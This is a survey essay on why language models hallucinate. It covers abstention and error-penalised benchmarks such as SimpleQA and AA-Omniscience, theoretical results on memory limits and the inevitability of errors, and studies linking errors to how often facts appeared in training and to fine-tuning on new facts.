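In a post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model has the higher accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1 point, the newer model would score −4 per 100 questions and the older one −51.

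For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and added a condition in which they prompted the models to make their best guess.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model when instructed to guess. If its other answers stayed about the same, only 9% of the additional guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. It had therefore been abstaining mostly on questions it was unlikely to get right.

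They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on four frontier models. A model answers each question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table gives average scores without and with this check.

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
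| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the scoring included a penalty, the check improved every score, whether or not the prompt stated the penalty. The penalty alone therefore seems to be enough to reward this kind of abstention. Stating the penalty did improve the scores of models without the check.

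Kalai and colleagues also report that their method raised accuracy by 1 or 2 percentage points when the prompt stated that errors carry no penalty. But in that condition the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain, so the gain doesn't show that a developer can add abstention without losing accuracy.

### Scores of current models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that subtracts points for errors but not for abstentions. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5. All four authors work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

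When *AA-Omniscience* launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to Claude's low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43, according to the benchmark's results page.

A new version of AA-Omniscience in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Carbon's is 11%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model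 did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained, so it differs from the share of answers that are false.

We can use these definitions to work out roughly how often Carbon and Fable were wrong, and what they would score under other penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
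| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable knows more of the answers, but it gave wrong answers to about 69% of the questions it didn't get right. With a penalty of 3, it would do little better than a model that always abstained. A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it knows very little and almost always abstains. On the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in that language, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough.

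The main rankings have begun to penalize errors. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, added AA-Omniscience and removed three tests, including MMLU-Pro. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%.

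For a model that is right on half of the questions and wrong on a quarter, this formula rewards an extra answer only if it has more than a 67% chance of being right. The formula can also penalize a correct answer. A model that was right on 68% of the questions and wrong on 22% would lose slightly by replacing an abstention with a correct answer, because its errors would then be divided by a smaller number. Other tests make up most of the index.

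### Do test scores shape training?

Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. They cite the benchmarks Google and OpenAI publish with their models, but they don't compare models trained under different scoring rules, which would test the claim directly. A binary reward in reinforcement learning would create the same incentive to guess, but their survey covers public benchmarks, not the rewards developers use in training.

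Some evidence also counts against a strong version of the claim. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its abstentions gave it a lower accuracy on SimpleQA than the older model. Scores on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 to 44 in less than a year, which would be surprising if binary tests prevented progress. However, the increase reflects both better knowledge and better abstention, and the test's own penalty may have encouraged it. OpenAI's post makes the more modest claim that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations. This seems reasonable, since the theory predicts that a base model will guess before anyone has scored it.

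### Do users want abstention?

A model that often abstains may frustrate people who would rather have a lead to check. WildBench's rubric reflects this preference by ranking an unhelpful reply below a fair one that contains errors. Some errors also do more harm than others. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a false statement about how much weight an elevator can carry. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but this ranking doesn't determine how likely to be correct an answer must be before the model should give it.

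Open rubrics avoid the question by stating the threshold in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state one, so a test with an unstated rule may be closer to ordinary use. They also acknowledge that, besides answering or saying "I don't know", a model could hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. They offer no evidence about what users prefer. In the SimpleQA comparison, telling GPT-5-mini to guess added almost ten wrong answers for every additional right one. Few people would want that ratio for facts they intend to rely on, though it might suit someone who can check each answer quickly.

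### Is "guess" a better word than "hallucination"?

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that the word "hallucination" makes guessing, an ordinary strategy, look like a bizarre malfunction. The essay compares a model to a student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin and writes "Thomas Edison" because a small chance of a point is better than no chance. Most students would be too embarrassed to invent a whole essay this way, but embarrassment doesn't stop a model.

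The comparison fits binary scoring well, but it is less accurate for pretraining. Log loss penalises a model for giving probability to the wrong words, because that leaves less for the right one, contrary to the essay's claim that wrong guesses go unpunished. However, the model can't decline to make a prediction during pretraining. The essay also says that features related to deception are active when models hallucinate, and takes this as a sign that the model knows what it is doing, but it doesn't describe the experiments.

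If a guess is an answer that the model itself rates as probably wrong, a stated penalty for errors should help to separate guesses from confident errors, because a model that was only guessing would abstain once the penalty was high enough. The four frontier models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, so some of their errors were probably guesses. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they still gave many answers whose chance of being right was too low to justify answering. Either they overestimated how often they were right, or they did not apply the rule in the prompt. Only the errors that disappeared as the penalty rose clearly fit this definition of a guess.

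## Can more data, memory or computation remove hallucination?

Rewarding abstention can reduce hallucination, but several papers claim that nothing can eliminate it. These claims rest on different assumptions. Kalai and Vempala assume a finite corpus and a calibrated model. Other theorems apply to models with limited memory, to models that a computer program can implement, or to learners that see only true examples. The papers also define errors differently, and under one definition even "I don't know" is usually a hallucination. Whether a particular system must hallucinate therefore depends on which of these assumptions hold for it.

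### Too little memory

Suppose a corpus contains every fact, so any statement missing from it is false. A model could then avoid hallucination by remembering which statements it had seen. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study how well a model can do this when it has too little memory to store the facts exactly. They assume that the facts are a random subset of all plausible statements, so no pattern distinguishes them from the rest. The model receives a statement and returns its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the statement is a fact.

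A Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970, does the same job with yes/no answers. It starts as a row of bits, all set to 0. To store a statement, the program computes a few positions from the text and sets those bits to 1. Suppose a row of ten bits stores two statements. "Ada was born on 3 March" sets bits 2 and 7, and "Ben was born on 9 June" sets bits 4 and 7. To check a statement, the program computes its positions and accepts the statement if those bits are all 1. The program will always accept the two stored statements. But if "Carl was born on 1 May" has positions 2 and 4, the program will accept that too, although nobody stored it.

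In the earlier example of 10,000 facts among 100 million statements, a Bloom filter with ten bits per fact and seven positions per statement accepts every fact and about 0.82% of the false statements. That is 819,000 false statements, or 82 for every fact.

Guo and Li work out how much better any other method could do. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores that facts receive and $\mu_N$ the distribution for false statements. When there are many facts but they make up a tiny share of all statements, the smallest possible memory is

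$$\text{bits per fact} = \min_{\mu_K,\,\mu_N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N)$$

with logarithms to base 2. The minimum covers all pairs of distributions that keep the two kinds of error within chosen limits. (Information theorists call a result of this kind a rate-distortion theorem, because it gives the memory that each level of error requires.) For a method that accepts every fact and a share $q$ of the false statements, the divergence is $\log_2(1/q)$, so each extra bit per fact halves the number of false statements that pass. With ten bits, the best possible method accepts one false statement in 1,024, or about 98,000 in the example.

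A model could instead store some facts precisely and forget the rest. If log loss measures the errors, however, this is not the best use of memory. Guo and Li prove that the optimum is unique. It gives every fact the same score $x^*$, gives that score to a share $q^*$ of the false statements as well, and gives all other false statements a score of 0:

$$x^* = e^{-\varepsilon_K}, \qquad q^* = \frac{\varepsilon_N}{-\ln(1-x^*)}$$

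Here $\varepsilon_K$ and $\varepsilon_N$ are the average losses allowed on facts and on false statements. Forgetting a fact adds a large loss because log loss heavily penalises a score near 0 for a true statement. Some false statements have exactly the same score as the facts, so no confidence threshold can separate the two.

$x^*$ depends on the mix of true and false statements in training. If facts make up a share $w$ of the mix, the score that minimises the total loss is $w/(w+(1-w)q^*)$. With $q^* = 1/1{,}024$ and equal numbers of true and false statements, this score is 0.999. If all 100 million statements appear equally often, it is 0.09. Each score is calibrated for its own mix. The theorem therefore explains highly confident errors best when a model is trained on a mix rich in facts and later scores statements that are mostly false.

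A system that only accepts or rejects statements can make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. The table applies Guo and Li's formula for this case, with ten bits per fact and a very large number of possible statements.

| Facts forgotten | False statements accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 25% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 4.2 million |

Forgetting half of the facts makes false acceptances about 4,000 times rarer. Guo and Li conclude that no finite memory can eliminate false acceptances unless the model rejects every statement, but this holds only in the limit of infinitely many possible statements. In the example with 100 million statements, about 14.7 bits per fact are enough to record exactly which 10,000 are true.

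To test the theory, they trained small transformers to distinguish 15,145 random 15-letter strings, the "facts", from all other strings. As predicted, some of the other strings scored as high as the facts. The overlap was clearest when the facts' scores were tightly concentrated. The divergence in the models' score distributions was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the same losses. When training gave little weight to the facts, both sets of scores spread out, which the theory does not predict. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter. The model with 15,145 parameters therefore stored about 2 bits per fact, which corresponds to a $q^*$ of about a quarter. Storing the strings exactly would take 58 bits per fact.

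Guo and Li also fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random ID numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs (the numbers that identify books), training only a small set of added parameters. Over twelve runs, the divergence averaged 18% above the minimum, and the models stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter.

These models were all classifiers, and their training included labelled false statements. The experiments support the theory as an account of recognition, but they don't show how many of a chatbot's false claims come from a lack of memory. Guo and Li argue that the memory limit matters even for models with billions of parameters, because training discourages pure memorisation, and because grammar and reasoning compete with random facts for the same memory and reduce the training loss by more.

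### Computable models and the diagonal argument

The argument in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) would hold even with unlimited memory. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning a program can work out its output for any prompt in finite time. A ground truth function $f$ gives exactly one correct output for each prompt. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from that of $f$ on at least one prompt.

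The proof constructs a truth that the models get wrong. It starts with a set of models that a program can list, including each model at every stage of its training, and puts all their answers in a table. It then defines the truth by changing the answers on the diagonal, shown here in bold.

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model state 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model state 1 | no | **no** | yes |
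| Model state 2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth $f$ | no | yes | no |

State 0 is wrong about question 0, state 1 about question 1, and so on, however long the list is. If an answer can be any text, we can also choose $f$'s answer to question $i$ so that it differs from the answers of all states up to $i$. State $i$ is then wrong about question $i$ and every later question, so every state makes infinitely many errors.

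The proof is sound, but it only weakly supports the paper's title. It constructs the truth $f$ to contradict a given set of models, so nothing connects $f$ with real facts. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, but users may never ask the questions that a model gets wrong. For any finite list of questions, some program gives all the right answers because it can store them. The definition also treats "I don't know" as an error unless $f$ gives that answer, so a chatbot that answered a million medical questions correctly and declined one would count as hallucinating.

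### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, first strengthen the negative result. They allow each prompt to have several acceptable outputs, and prove that there is some assignment of acceptable outputs to prompts for which every computable model is wrong on infinitely many prompts. No program can compute this assignment, since that program would be a model without errors.

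They respond to the negative result by pointing out that infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose we number all prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and users send prompt $i$ with probability $2^{-i}$. A model that is wrong about every prompt after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but a user sees one only about once in a million prompts.

Their main theorem covers every distribution of prompts and every truth with at least one acceptable output per prompt. Given enough examples, a suitable training method makes the probability of hallucination as small as we like, with a confidence as close to 100% as we like. It requires the following:

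- The training prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as users' prompts.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- The model can store all the examples.

To know in advance how many examples are enough, we also need a guarantee that long prompts are rare.

The proof uses a method called Rote Memorizer, which stores each training prompt with its answer and outputs an empty string for any other prompt. Its error rate is therefore at most the missing mass of prompts, which falls towards zero for any fixed distribution as the training data grow.

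The amount of data required can be enormous. Suppose that just over 99.5% of prompts have at most ten letters from a 26-letter alphabet. The formula of Suzuki and colleagues then requires about $3 \times 10^{19}$ examples to guarantee a hallucination rate below 1% with 99% confidence. They also show that, without further assumptions, the data any method needs can grow exponentially with prompt length.

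No fixed number of examples guarantees a low error rate for every distribution. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any training method and any fixed amount of data, some truth and some distribution of prompts lead to an average error rate of at least one half. This "no free lunch" result does not assume calibration. A guarantee for a fixed amount of data therefore needs some assumption about which truths or prompts are likely. *No Free Lunch* (2025), by Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, belongs to a related group of theories. In these theories, as Guo and Li summarise them, a model can only guess about random facts it has not seen.

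Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, we should blame the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. This seems right, although it doesn't show that developers can obtain enough data. They are less accurate in attributing Kalai and Vempala's result to a difference between the training distribution and the real one, because the two are the same in that theory.

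### Learning from true statements alone

Rote Memorizer only repeats stored answers, whereas people expect a language model to produce new statements. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies whether a learner can eventually do this without errors when it sees only true examples. In this theory, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, one of which is the true language $K$. An opponent shows it the members of $K$ one at a time, in any order, so that every member eventually appears. After each one, the learner outputs a string it has not been shown, and nobody tells it whether the output was valid. The learner succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its outputs are in $K$.

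For example, let the strings be the integers. The candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer $a$, the set $P_a$ of all integers from $a$ upward. The learner can always output one more than the largest number it has seen. Every candidate that contains the numbers seen so far also contains this one, so the learner never makes an error.

Working out which candidate is true can be impossible. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses $P_0$, then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses $P_{-1}$, and so on. If the learner fails to make the next guess, the opponent keeps counting upwards, and the true candidate is the one the learner did not guess. If the learner makes every guess, the opponent eventually shows every integer, and the learner never settles on an answer.

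Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation, unlike identification, is possible for every countable list of candidates, meaning one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain why a learner can fail if it simply generates from the first candidate that fits the examples. If the set of all integers comes first on the list, it fits any examples the opponent shows, so the learner might output negative numbers forever when the true set is $P_0$.

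*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the successful method, which looks for smaller candidates. At step $n$, the learner takes the first $n$ candidates and discards any that lack a number it has seen. It then keeps a candidate only if it lies inside every earlier one that remains, and generates from the last one kept. Suppose the list begins with all integers, $P_0$, $P_1$, $P_{-1}$ and $P_2$, and the truth is $P_{-1}$. Once the opponent has shown −1, only the first and fourth of these fit, and any later candidate the learner keeps must lie inside $P_{-1}$, so its outputs are then all true.

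This is consistent with the innovation theorems, under which a model that produces unseen statements almost certainly hallucinates. Those theorems assume that facts are arbitrary, whereas here the learner can use the list of candidates to infer new truths from old ones. The list must include the true language, much as a posterior can favour the right source only if training included it.

### Validity against breadth

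The learner that counts upwards avoids errors by leaving a lot out. If the truth is all integers and the opponent starts at 0, the learner will never state a negative number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this narrowness to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few of the possible kinds of output. They left open whether learners have to sacrifice breadth. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports that later work resolved the question for a large family of language models.

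An example with integers shows why the two aims conflict. Suppose a model must eventually be able to output every unseen member of $K$ and nothing else. The opponent shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the model's possible outputs include no negative numbers. This must happen eventually, because the truth could be $P_0$, which has no negative numbers. The opponent then shows −1 and counts upwards until the possible outputs include nothing below −1, and continues in the same way. If this goes on forever, the truth is the set of all integers, but the model has wrongly excluded some of them infinitely often.

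The learner can still achieve partial breadth. It could fill any gaps between the lowest and highest numbers it has seen, again without risk. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) cites a result by Kleinberg and Wei that, for any countable list of candidate languages, a learner can cover at least half of the true language, measured by density. No better guarantee is possible, because the opponent may show the other half first.

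Panigrahi and colleagues then allow the learner to make infinitely many errors and limit only their long-run rate. A learner that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making errors, but it has made only 1,000 after a million steps, and its error rate approaches zero. With countable lists, a learner can stop making errors altogether. But for every rate $\beta$ above 0 and up to 1, they prove that there is an uncountable collection whose lowest achievable error rate is $\beta$. They prove a similar hierarchy for combinations of error rate and breadth.

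In the worst collections, an opponent can make every output false. Suppose each of infinitely many people has a favourite number, and any combination of numbers is possible. The opponent goes through the people in order and gives each a number that the learner has not yet claimed for them. Every new claim is then false, whether the learner makes it before or after the opponent reveals that person's number. This does not contradict the positive theorem, because the possible combinations are uncountable.

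A learner can also have a low error rate while making many different false statements. If it repeats a few true strings most of the time and outputs a new false one at every hundredth step, its error rate is 1%, although most of its distinct outputs may be false. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore prove a separate hierarchy for learners that cannot repeat an output. Their theorems establish that certain collections exist, so they can't be used to predict the error rate for actual human knowledge.

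### A table that abstains

Some systems never hallucinate. If we change Rote Memorizer to output "I don't know" instead of an empty string, and all its stored answers are true, it will never make a false claim. Kalai and colleagues use a similar example, a question-and-answer database with a calculator, to argue that hallucination is not inevitable.

Such a table avoids each theorem in a different way. It is badly calibrated as a model of text, because it gives unseen facts no probability. It needs enough memory for its entries, but we can make it smaller by deleting some. For a table of 10,000 birthdays of people whose names come from a billion possibilities, 27 bits per entry would be enough, or about 34 kilobytes in total. The table does hallucinate under Xu and colleagues' definition, but only because they count abstentions as errors. And it doesn't meet the rules of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's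 game, which requires a new string at every step.

But the table can answer only the questions it contains. It abstains on a rephrased question unless another program recognises the new wording, and that program can make mistakes. It can't combine two stored facts or write a letter. If the missing mass of questions is 0.2, it abstains on a fifth of the questions it receives. Its entries can also become false, as when Kazakhstan renamed its capital in 2019 and again in 2022. So the counterexample refutes the claim that every system must hallucinate, but it doesn't show how far a useful, general system can avoid hallucinating.

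### What retrieval and feedback change

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Feedback here means labels that mark which of the learner's statements are false. The table shows how retrieval and feedback affect each theorem's assumptions.

| Theorem | Effect of retrieval | Effect of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Missing-mass bound | The prompt can supply facts that training lacked | Penalties for errors can move the model away from calibration towards abstention |
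| Memory limit | Documents add memory outside the model | None by itself, since training already includes labelled false statements |
| Diagonal argument | None if the combined system is computable | None, since the theorem covers every stage of training |
| Generation from true examples | Supplies more true examples | Rules out candidate languages that contain false statements |

Guo and Li argue for retrieval on the grounds that memory is no longer a limit when the facts are in an external store. The diagonal argument, which shows that a computable model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations, is a weaker reason to use retrieval, because it also applies to a model combined with a search program and a finite database, which is still a computable system. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses the diagonal argument to conclude that outside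 aids such as retrieval are indispensable. Retrieval helps because it supplies relevant facts, and it can fail if the search misses the right document or the document is wrong.

Feedback makes a larger difference to learning from examples. Suppose the truth is $P_{-5}$. A learner that sees only true numbers can never rule out −6, but a single label marking −6 as false rules out the set of all integers and every candidate that starts below −5. More generally, suppose every string eventually receives a true or false label, and the learner always picks the first candidate in the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate before the true one disagrees with it about some string. Once those strings have labels, the learner settles on the true language and can generate all of it without errors. This removes the conflict between breadth and validity for any countable list.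 Feedback would not help with the favourite numbers, because labels about some people give no information about anyone else.

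## Do errors follow how often a fact appeared in training?

The missing-mass bound of Kalai and Vempala implies that a calibrated model will hallucinate at a rate at least about equal to the share of singletons (facts that appear exactly once) in its corpus. The bound applies to the total number of false statements and doesn't imply that the model will get the singletons wrong, since a model with a perfect memory would retain a fact after seeing it once. Real models often forget, so a broader prediction is that errors should concentrate on facts that appeared once or never in training, and that models should correctly recall facts that appeared many times.

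### Changing the share of singletons

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the prediction about the total by building corpora with different shares of singletons. Their facts were film records from the database IMDb, each with an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They copied each record a random number of times, using a Pareto distribution to make a few records very common, and then drew 10,000 records with replacement. Corpora with a more extreme imbalance had fewer singletons. They then trained bigram models, which predict each entry from the one before it, and generated 10,000 records from each model.

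As the singleton share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. At a share of 100%, a rate of 50% satisfies the bound only if miscalibration is at least about 0.45, allowing 0.05 for sampling error. Miscalibration also rose with the singleton share, but Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not strictly check whether it held. They also found that the numerical relationship between the three quantities varied a lot with the model and the data.

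A bigram model can hallucinate without any singletons. Suppose a corpus contains only two films, both dramas, one from 1999 and one from 2010, and repeats each record 5,000 times. The model generates the year from the genre alone, so half of the records it generates have the wrong year. In the experiment, corpora with more singletons also contained more distinct records, which gave the models more chances to mix up records in this way. The results therefore show that hallucination rises with the singleton share, but not how much of it comes from missing facts.

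Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, all older language models, on 10,000 samples of invented biographies. The singleton share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. With fewer singletons, the models learned faster, answered more questions correctly and hallucinated less when they wrote freely. But the corpora with fewer singletons again had fewer distinct biographies to learn. A better comparison would keep the numbers of distinct biographies and documents fixed. For example, one corpus could contain 5,000 biographies twice each, for a singleton share of 0%, and another could contain 4,000 once and 1,000 six times, for a share of 40%.

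### Repeating selected examples

Under the bound, a miscalibrated model can hallucinate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated some of the training examples without changing the singleton share. In a bigram experiment with 5,000 records, they added one count for each pair of entries in 312 of them. This halved the hallucination rate in some cases, a large effect for a change that raised those records' share of the corpus from about 6% to 12%.

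In another experiment, they trained T5-Small on data with a singleton share of 28%, then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. Hallucination fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving without the repetition.

Much of this fall may occur because the model's output becomes less varied. Ten copies of 5% of the biographies make up about 34% of the data in the last stage. If 34% of the model's output restates those biographies without errors, and the model otherwise behaves as before, its hallucination rate will fall by about a third. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may come to favour the repeated facts.

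The result also depends on the type of model. In both GPT-2 models, repetition at the end of training increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%. The 40% reduction in T5 may not carry over to current chatbots, because nearly all of them share GPT-2's decoder-only design, which T5 does not use.

### Counting documents in real corpora

Real corpora don't come with a list of facts, so researchers count facts indirectly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted documents that mention both the main subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents matched, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

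On another set of questions, people who could read the relevant text did best when few documents matched, so questions about rarer facts were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then retrained it from scratch without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, which suggests that those documents caused the correct answers. Accuracy changed little on questions with few matching documents, most of which the original model had already got wrong.

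The missing-mass theory does not explain why accuracy keeps rising between ten and 10,000 documents, because a fact that appears in ten documents isn't missing. The counts are imprecise, since only 33% of the matching documents that the researchers checked contained enough information to answer the question. But if each of ten documents independently had a 33% chance of containing the answer, at least one would contain it 98% of the time. Limited memory or slow learning is a more likely explanation. The study also provides little evidence about facts absent from training, because the researchers discarded questions with no matching documents as probable matching errors.

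*NanoKnow* (2026) reports a similar pattern for nanochat, a small model with public training data. The model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 training documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. Accuracy also tended to rise with frequency when the prompt included supporting text, so part of the relationship probably has a cause other than recall, such as the model being better at reading about familiar subjects.

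*LUMOS* (2026) compares seen with unseen facts in OLMo 2, another model with public training data. The model correctly answered 70–79% of questions drawn from its training data and 33–37% of questions about events after its release. The gap is consistent with the prediction for unseen facts, although questions about recent news may also be harder for other reasons.

When a model's training data are secret, researchers have to rely on counts from public corpora. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) cautions that these counts establish only an association, because the real training mixture may differ. They may still be a reasonable approximation. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts across five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so facts that were rare in one corpus tended to be rare in the others.

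*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) found a positive association between singletons and discovery, and suggests that models can successfully go beyond their training data when the unseen region has a structure they can learn. The missing-mass theory excludes such cases by assuming that nothing distinguishes unseen facts from unseen falsehoods.

### When false answers appear during training

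In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies to see when a model learns a fact. They measured the loss on details such as birthplaces and employers. The test biographies described the same people in new wordings, so the models could not succeed by repeating memorised sentences.

The models learned in three phases. They quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Their loss then plateaued at the lowest level possible without information about individuals. Finally, they began to connect details with names. The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. According to Zucchet and colleagues, the final model does not retain data from before the end of the plateau. A fact that appears only once, early in training, would therefore be lost.

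Learning also depended on how often other facts appeared. A model that trained first on some of the people, and then on all 128,000, reached 94.9% accuracy. A model that trained on only 83,000 people learned nearly all of their details, or about 63% of the details for the full population. Zucchet and colleagues argue that repetition early in training helps the model form a general mechanism for recalling facts, which it can then use for other people.

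The model began to give confident false answers shortly after the plateau, as it started to learn correct ones. Its loss on the details of 16,000 people absent from training rose above that of an ideal predictor with no information about individuals, which means the model was favouring particular wrong answers. It was still less confident about these people than about those it had seen.

The missing-mass theory does not predict this overconfidence. An ideal model would also guess a stranger's birthplace, but it would give each possible answer a probability that matched its frequency in the population. The overconfidence may arise because training used a fixed set of people, so after a while no new names appeared and log loss stopped penalising overconfidence about them. But Zucchet and colleagues report that gradually increasing the population made little difference, so this is probably not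 the whole explanation.

### Adding new facts by fine-tuning

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people only partly prevented this. Fine-tuning on people who had been rare in the original training did not cause the collapse and raised accuracy on them from about 50% to almost 70%. Earlier exposure to a person therefore seems to make later training on that person much less damaging to what the model has learned about others.

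Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem in Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the correct answer in 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. With an equal mixture, accuracy on the other questions peaked at 43.0%. At that point the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, which had done almost no harm. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned all of them, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Across the mixtures, Gekhman and colleagues fitted

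$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

where $K$ is the number of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, as a share of all the fine-tuning examples, and $U$ is the same share for unknown facts. In the equal mixture, learning all the unknown facts raises $U$ to 0.5 and should cost about 4 percentage points, which is close to the observed fall.

When the fine-tuning data contained only unknown facts, accuracy on questions that the original model had reliably answered fell from 96% early in training to 56% at the end. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could impair answers about who founded a company.

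Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support. Zucchet and colleagues instead suggest that new facts overwrite stored associations, because a tiny network without attention showed the same pattern. Both mechanisms could operate together.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", and accuracy on the questions that the model answered stayed at 61.8% throughout. We can't tell from this result which explanation is right, because the change removed both the unsupported answers and the new facts. At the early stopping point, the change reduced wrong answers from 57% to about 22% of all test questions, but it also reduced right answers from 43% to 36%.

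### When common associations displace rarer ones

Language models invent references to widely listed works, which is a problem for the idea that repeated facts are safe from hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited model capacity is the cause. They note that this would justify looking up facts in a database even if it contained only the training data. They don't compare error rates for much-cited and little-cited works, which would test more directly whether repetition reduces errors in references.

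A model can also credit a well-known author with someone else's work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. It named Kaplan, an author of a better-known paper on scaling laws. *RPDR* (2026) likewise describes language models as prone to confusing rare facts with more popular ones.

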